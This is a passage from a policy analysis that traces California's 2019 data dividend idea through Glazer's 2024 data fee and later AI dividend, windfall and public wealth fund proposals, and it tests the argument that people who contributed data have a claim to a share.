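The ruling does not bind other states, and it is not final because Maryland appealed in September (MediaPost, *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax*, 2026). California was among the states that waited to see whether Maryland's tax would hold up, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026). That may help explain why California did not enact a data tax after 2021, but it has no bearing on 2019, when Maryland had not yet passed its law.

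### The 2024 fight over paying for news

Five years after Newsom's speech, California came close to taxing companies for using people's data. State senator Steve Glazer's SB 1327 proposed a "data extraction mitigation fee" to support local journalism. He compared it to fees on companies that release chemicals into the environment. Glazer (2024) told the Senate that a company would owe the fee if it acquired Californians' data "without compensation", used it to sell advertising and earned more than $2.5 billion a year from advertising in the state. The proposed rate was 7.25 percent, the same as California's sales tax.

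The Los Angeles Times column estimated that the fee would raise $1 billion a year from Google, Amazon and Meta. At 7.25 percent, that implies nearly $14 billion in taxable revenue. About half the money would have funded tax credits for employing journalists, and 40 percent would have gone to schools. The fee was a data dividend in the broad sense of the term. The expected $1 billion, about $26 per Californian, was not far below the $1.31 billion the working group had used as an illustration.

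Unlike the 2019 proposal, Glazer's bill had a definite design and did not require anyone to price an individual's data. It would have taxed sales to advertisers by companies that give users a service in exchange for showing them ads or collecting their data. It also avoided Maryland's apportionment problem by using a single rate and counting only California revenue. The Internet Tax Freedom Act remained a threat. Peter Blocker of CalTax, a business-backed taxpayers' association, raised it at the bill's first hearing, where several senators voted yes despite misgivings (Kearns and Capouet, 2024).

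Glazer called the charge a fee, but his bill still needed a two-thirds vote. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Income taxation* (2024) listed the requirement as 27 votes, and the Senate passed the bill 27 to 7 on June 27, according to CalTax's *Internet Taxes Approved by Senate* (2024).

Glazer's proposed fee went no further. A separate bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks would have made large platforms pay news outlets for their articles. Google spent a record $11 million lobbying against the two proposals, and the platforms ran advertisements attacking an "internet tax". In August, Newsom, Wicks and Google announced a deal that required no legislation. CalMatters (2026) reported that the state would contribute $70 million over five years and Google $55 million, and that Google would continue its existing grants of $10 million a year. The total was $175 million, or $35 million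 a year, less than 4 percent of what Glazer's fee was expected to raise. Early accounts had put the total near $250 million.

Even that money mostly did not arrive. In May 2025, Newsom cut the state's first payment to $10 million, and Google said it would match only that amount. His January 2026 budget proposal included no more money, and none of the $20 million had reached a newsroom by then.

Hertzberg, who had been Wicks's chief negotiator and was by then out of office, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "no way" Newsom would have signed either bill, because he "viewed them as a tax". Hertzberg had an interest in presenting his deal as the only one available, but Newsom's statement supports his account. Newsom praised the agreement for raising money "without imposing new taxes on Californians".

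A clearer definition or a better way to value data probably would not have been enough to get a data dividend enacted in 2019. In 2024, Glazer had a specific plan and the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and he still lost to a governor who did not want a tax and companies willing to spend heavily against one. The companies' methods that year also suggest how they might have fought a data dividend, had anyone introduced one.

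Newsom's opposition five years later to a data tax that would have subsidized news companies is weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2019. No data tax reached him that year, and subsidizing news companies is a different purpose from paying residents. The failed Washington bill that his office had mentioned to reporters was also a tax. He may have become more averse to taxes after 2019, or he may never have meant to propose one. His office published nothing that shows which explanation is correct.

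## Is the data dividend a forerunner of AI dividends and windfall sharing?

Newsom's idea never became a bill, but by the summer of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI and Newsom himself had all called for the public to own a stake in AI. Depending on the definition, the 2019 proposal could count as a forerunner of these plans if later authors cited it, if the same people carried it on, or if the plans merely resemble it.

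### Who cites the 2019 proposal

Few later proposals mention Newsom's speech, and the clearest references come from people who had promoted data dividends. Vincent, a co-author of the working group's report, recalled Newsom's proposal in June 2026 and wrote that Senator Bernie Sanders's reasons for an AI fund matched the report's arguments "pretty closely", though he did not suggest that Sanders had read the report. The Senate office's announcement of Sanders's bill, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, names Norway and Alaska as precedents but not California.

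The other explicit reference is in *Universal Basic Capital* by Berggruen and Gardels, the founders of the Berggruen Institute, which published the working group's plan. They credit Newsom with raising the idea of a data dividend and present it as one way to pay for a public investment fund.

Other sources don't mention the speech, even where a reference would be natural. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) discusses Sanders's bill and OpenAI's ideas without naming Newsom, although the organization hosts the working group's draft on its website. The piece starts from an internal memo that circulated among the leaders of the AI company Anthropic in the summer of 2021 and recently became public in a lawsuit. The memo proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company, in which the people who supplied the data would own shares in proportion to what they contributed.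 That proposal is closer to Lanier and Weyl's idea of data as labor, which is older than Newsom's speech.

The working group connected the data dividend to AI well before ChatGPT appeared. The full title of the 2019 simulation study by Vincent and his colleagues describes data dividends as a means of "sharing the profits of artificial intelligence". The California Data Dividends Working Group wrote in 2020 that AI relies as much on the people who contribute data as on software developers, and that all Californians could say "we" had created it. Newsom's speech had talked about consumers and their personal data, and the group extended that idea to a public claim on AI.

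### The Berggruen Institute and universal basic capital

Universal basic capital means giving every resident a stake in assets such as shares or a public fund, instead of or in addition to cash income. The Berggruen Institute has promoted both this and the data dividend, so it is the strongest institutional link between 2019 and the present. According to the institute's *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world*, its California committee works to bring technology entrepreneurs and Governor Newsom together on universal basic capital.

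Berggruen and Gardels write that after the speech Newsom asked the Institute to help work out how a data dividend might function. If he did, his request is the closest known thing to an official follow-up. But this is the founders' own account, and they place the idea in Newsom's inaugural address, which he gave a month before the speech. The Berggruen Institute's white paper says the proposal "spurred" its authors to form a group, which could have happened with or without a request from the governor.

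The Blue Sky Consulting Group, headed by former state finance director Tim Gage, modeled a 1 percent tax on California revenue from targeted advertising, sales of personal data and platforms that connect users. Only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue would pay. On 2021 figures, the tax would have raised $434 million a year for a state fund in which every adult had an account.

That is about $11 per Californian, a third of the working group's illustrative $33. Investing the money would make the first payments smaller. After ten years the fund would hold $4.3 billion, not counting returns, and drawing 5 percent would pay each resident less than $6 a year. The authors expect that the tax would raise much more today. They say its definition would probably have to expand to cover companies that build AI models, and they see a clear risk that companies would leave if California acted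 alone.

The two ideas are connected, but universal basic capital did not grow out of the data dividend. The Berggruen Institute traced its data plan to principles in *Renovating Democracy*, a book its founders published in 2019. In their later essay, the data dividend is one of several possible sources of money, along with ordinary budget funds and $1,000 loans to children, which the children would repay at 18.

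Another version of the dividend did not depend on data. The Berggruen Institute describes an op-ed by three of its associates: Bob Hertzberg, then majority leader of the state senate, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Evan Spiegel of Snap. They proposed a fund that would start with California's post-pandemic budget surplus and add shares that companies would donate in return for a tax benefit. Hertzberg had called the data dividend "a hard problem to solve". Giving people shares bought with surplus money avoids that problem because nobody has to work out what data is worth.

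### The later schemes

The earliest of the AI schemes, set out in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, has the least in common with Newsom's. The paper came out ten months after the speech. It proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any "extremely large profits", meaning profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough in AI that transforms the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms caused by the AI that earned it.

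Timing matters because a company that expects never to earn such profits gives up little by promising to share them, so it may agree now to something it would resist later. The weakness is that a company can decline to sign. A company with high profits that fall short of a windfall also owes nothing, however much of the public's data it has used, whereas under a data dividend it would pay from the start.

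By 2023 researchers were discussing claims based on data together with claims to windfall profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the Windfall Clause as a middle way to spread AI profits, since taxes might not be enough if a few laboratories made monopoly profits. In the same passage, it argues that sharing profits also acknowledges the human labor and creativity behind AI, including training data that took centuries to produce.

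The proposal most similar to the data dividend appeared that June. In *The AI Dividend*, computer scientist Barath Raghavan and security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) proposed that large technology companies pay a fee whenever their models generate text or images, unless every piece of training data came with explicit permission. The Commerce Department would collect the fees and divide them equally among all US adults each quarter. In return, the companies would receive a license to train on public data.

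*The AI Dividend*, Schneier's republished version of the essay, sets the starting fee at a tenth of a cent per word and predicts a dividend of "a couple hundred dollars" a year. A $200 dividend would require AI to generate 200,000 words a year per adult, or about 550 a day. That is plausible, but the fee is higher than it sounds. A 500-word answer would cost the provider 50 cents, and a million words of drafts and computer code would cost $1,000, whether or not anyone made money from them. Raghavan and Schneier replied that AI would still be far cheaper than human writers.

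The 2026 proposals are much larger because they take shares in companies. Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Fortune (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could use them to block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says 5 percent of it a year would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000.

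The division is correct, but the fund would hold stock rather than cash, so it could pay out $350 billion a year only if the companies paid that much in dividends or the commission sold shares, which would gradually reduce its votes. Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the stock, but the fund and the checks would still shrink.

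OpenAI has proposed a gentler version, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, as Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt their products, and could distribute the returns directly. OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to decide where the money would come from. It calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

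OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain valuation give a fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about a fifth of each company after ten years and would need about 28 years to reach the half that Sanders wants at once.

| Scheme | Ground of the claim | Payer | What is charged | Trigger | Recipient and form |
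|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's data dividend (2019) | People's data has value and belongs to them | Technology companies | Not specified | Not specified | Consumers, in no specified form |
| Working group's plan (2020) | Californians' pooled data | Companies holding many Californians' data | California revenue | Number of Californians in the data | Californians, through public goods |
| Berggruen fund tax | Californians' pooled data | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue | 1% of certain California revenue | Revenue from platforms, targeted ads or data sales | California adults, through accounts in a fund |
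| Windfall Clause (2019) | Exceptional profit | AI companies that volunteer | Part of profits | Profits that require transformative AI | Humanity, through donations |
| AI dividend (2023) | Public data used in training | Companies with over $10 million in revenue, and all foreign providers | Each word or image generated | Training on any data without explicit permission | US adults, in equal cash payments |
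| OpenAI's fund (2026) | Everyone should share in AI-driven growth | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Citizens, through a fund that may pay cash |
| Sanders's bill (2026) | AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge | AI companies with over $200 million in sales | Half their stock, once | Passing the sales threshold | Everyone in the US, in cash and later perhaps services |

The 2023 AI dividend and Sanders's bill resemble the working group's plan mainly in their justification. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists as Sanders's first reason that everyone except the AI companies produced the content their models learned from, and should be compensated for it. Both schemes are structured more like Alaska's dividend, which their proponents cite.

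Schneier himself thinks there are better ways to share AI's gains than a fund that holds company stock. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) argue that a government that owns half of an industry will want it to grow, even if that harms workers and users. They point to Norway, where they believe the state's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. They would rather the government tax AI companies and build publicly run models to compete with them.

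Their warning is sound, but a tax reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. A government that collects a fee on every word still gains when more words are produced. However, a shareholder's wealth can fall the day a regulator announces an investigation, while tax revenue falls only if the company's business declines.

### Testing the claim from contributed data

The data dividend, the 2023 plan and Sanders's bill all justify a public share on the ground that people contributed the data. Three other grounds could justify one: that taxpayers helped pay for the technology, that AI is taking people's work, or that the profits are so large that no company should keep them all. Some difficult cases show how much each ground can justify.

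A retired farmer in California who has never gone online may appear in a neighbor's photographs or a county land record, but she has contributed almost no data. Raghavan and Schneier would pay her anyway, on the ground that nobody can determine whose data matters most to a model. This is a good reason to pay people equally when their contributions are unknown, but a poor reason to pay someone whose contribution is known to be close to zero. The working group's "we" would include her too, but her claim would then rest on being a Californian rather than on her data.

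Her claim differs under the other grounds. If her taxes helped pay for university research or public computing, she has a claim as an investor. She has no claim for lost work, since she has retired. Exceptional profit is a reason for the company to give money up, but giving it to her requires another reason, such as need or equality.

If dividends are based on contribution, a programmer in Nairobi who has spent years answering questions on public forums has a far better claim than the farmer, yet California's plan and the national dividends would pay the farmer but not her. One blogger made this objection to Schneier's proposal in a response also titled *The AI Dividend*, arguing that the public on the internet is global, and so are the rights that AI companies infringe.

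Raghavan and Schneier answer that American data is the most valuable in models used in America, and that other countries can charge fees on AI used within their borders. The first claim is doubtful for computer code, which works the same everywhere. The fees would give Kenya money in proportion to how much AI Kenyans use, which has little to do with what they contributed. Vincent finds a single global fund "morally attractive" for this reason, although he thinks national funds that pass on part of their revenue are more realistic.

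The Windfall Clause avoids this difficulty because its beneficiary is humanity. The programmer could also claim compensation if AI took her job, but she would have to find someone to pay it, since Californian companies can displace workers in countries that cannot tax them. Public investment helps her least, because her taxes did not fund American research and she could only claim a share of AI that her own government paid for. RadicalxChange considers public investment the strongest case for public ownership where states build their own AI, because there "the taxpayer is already the investor".

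The last case is a model whose developer licensed all its training data. The contributors agreed to a price, so they have no obvious claim to a further dividend. They could still complain, as Lanier and Weyl did, that a dominant buyer held the price down. Better bargaining would remedy that, and RadicalxChange wants an exemption from antitrust law so that writers and artists can negotiate together.

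Raghavan and Schneier's exemption is too narrow to handle this case well. It applies only if a model uses exclusively private data whose creators explicitly granted rights to AI use when they created it. A newspaper archive from 1995 could never qualify, even if the developer paid every reporter. A single public web page in the training data would also trigger the full fee.

Vincent's 2026 proposal is more flexible. He would replace the working group's user count, which misses people whose writing trained a model but who never used the company's products. He would presume that part of a capable, profitable AI system's earnings comes from shared data and tax the company on that part, but the company could lower its bill by proving otherwise. Suppose a system earns $10 billion beyond a normal return and the presumed share is half. The company would be taxed on $5 billion, or on $2.5 billion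 if it could show that half of the data that mattered came from licensed or similarly accountable sources. A company whose model used only licensed data would owe almost nothing. The proof would be difficult because auditors would have to judge which data gave a model which abilities, and Vincent concedes that such attribution will always be imperfect.

Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, raises the question of whether the people whose data trained the first model have a claim on the second. Schneier's 2023 essay argued that a synthetic substitute for people's data would be very expensive and almost certainly give worse results. Vincent's argument doesn't depend on quality. Somebody's writing trained the model that produced the synthetic text, so he would have the obligation pass down with it, which would keep companies from avoiding the obligation by using synthetic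 data. After several generations, though, the original writers' contribution becomes very hard to measure, and a company could reasonably say that the results came mostly from its own methods.

None of this affects the remaining grounds. A translator who loses her job to a model is no better off if the model was trained on licensed text rather than scraped text. Paying for data also does not make a company's profits smaller.

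People's contribution of data is therefore best used to argue that companies should pay, and is a poor guide to who should receive the money. A prolific foreign programmer would have a stronger claim than a Californian who is never online, but a state dividend would favor the Californian. Companies can also end claims based on contribution by buying licenses. A scheme that pays all residents equally for decades needs at least one other justification.

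### Newsom's return to the subject in 2026

Newsom has returned to the idea of sharing technology wealth, but on different grounds. On May 21, 2026, he signed an order on AI and jobs. The California Governor's Office's press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), says the order directs the state to explore "universal basic capital concepts". That phrase does not appear in the signed text, the office's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026).

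The order calls for the state's labor agency to review safety nets for displaced workers, including severance paid in stock, and for the business development office to look at ways to expand employee ownership. Stock severance and employee ownership would give capital to certain workers, not to every resident. The order also mentions CalKIDS, an existing program that puts up to $1,500 into savings accounts for children's education. Berggruen and Gardels count CalKIDS as an early form of universal basic capital, but technology companies' profits do not fund it.

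One paragraph of the order comes closer to a dividend. Under it, the Government Operations Agency is to propose ways to encourage AI that serves the public good, possibly including "voluntary or mandatory programs that direct a portion of revenue" from AI companies. The money would support useful AI projects that the market would not fund. Residents would receive neither cash nor shares, and the order does not cite their data as the reason for sharing revenue. This is closer to the Windfall Clause than to Newsom's 2019 idea, except that companies would not need extraordinary profits before they paid. A mandatory program could require a two-thirds vote, as Glazer's data fee did.

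The agency's options were due by October 15, and the labor agency's review by November 17. It is unclear whether either agency met its deadline. The order requires them to report to the governor but does not require anyone to publish the results, so the recommendations may exist without being public.

Two documents the state released around those dates deal with other matters. On October 13 Newsom announced the results of an online consultation that the order tells agencies to consider. Profit sharing was not among the themes with the most support, which were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The recommendations Newsom released on November 18, a day after the labor agency's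 deadline, came from a separate September order and concern safety testing and emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

In 2026, Newsom opposed a health care union's ballot measure for a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of California's billionaires. ArcaMax reported that at a public event in May he suggested universal basic income and universal basic capital instead, with public wealth funds that would let citizens earn money from investments in AI. In June he called for a national tax on billionaires and a public stake in AI, according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax* (2026).

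One can coherently support taxing billionaires nationally but not in one state, because a billionaire can move from California to Nevada much more easily than he can escape federal tax. Berggruen and Gardels have the same worry about companies. But the position was also convenient for Newsom, since a governor can endorse a federal tax without having to write, pass or collect it. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom’s populist act*, reports that Newsom made his national pitch after failing to keep the state measure off the ballot, as he prepared to leave office.

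Voters rejected the state tax in November (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Opponents had argued that it would drive the wealthy out of California. The result is weak evidence of how voters would treat a data or AI tax, which would fall on companies' revenue or stock rather than the personal fortunes of a few residents.
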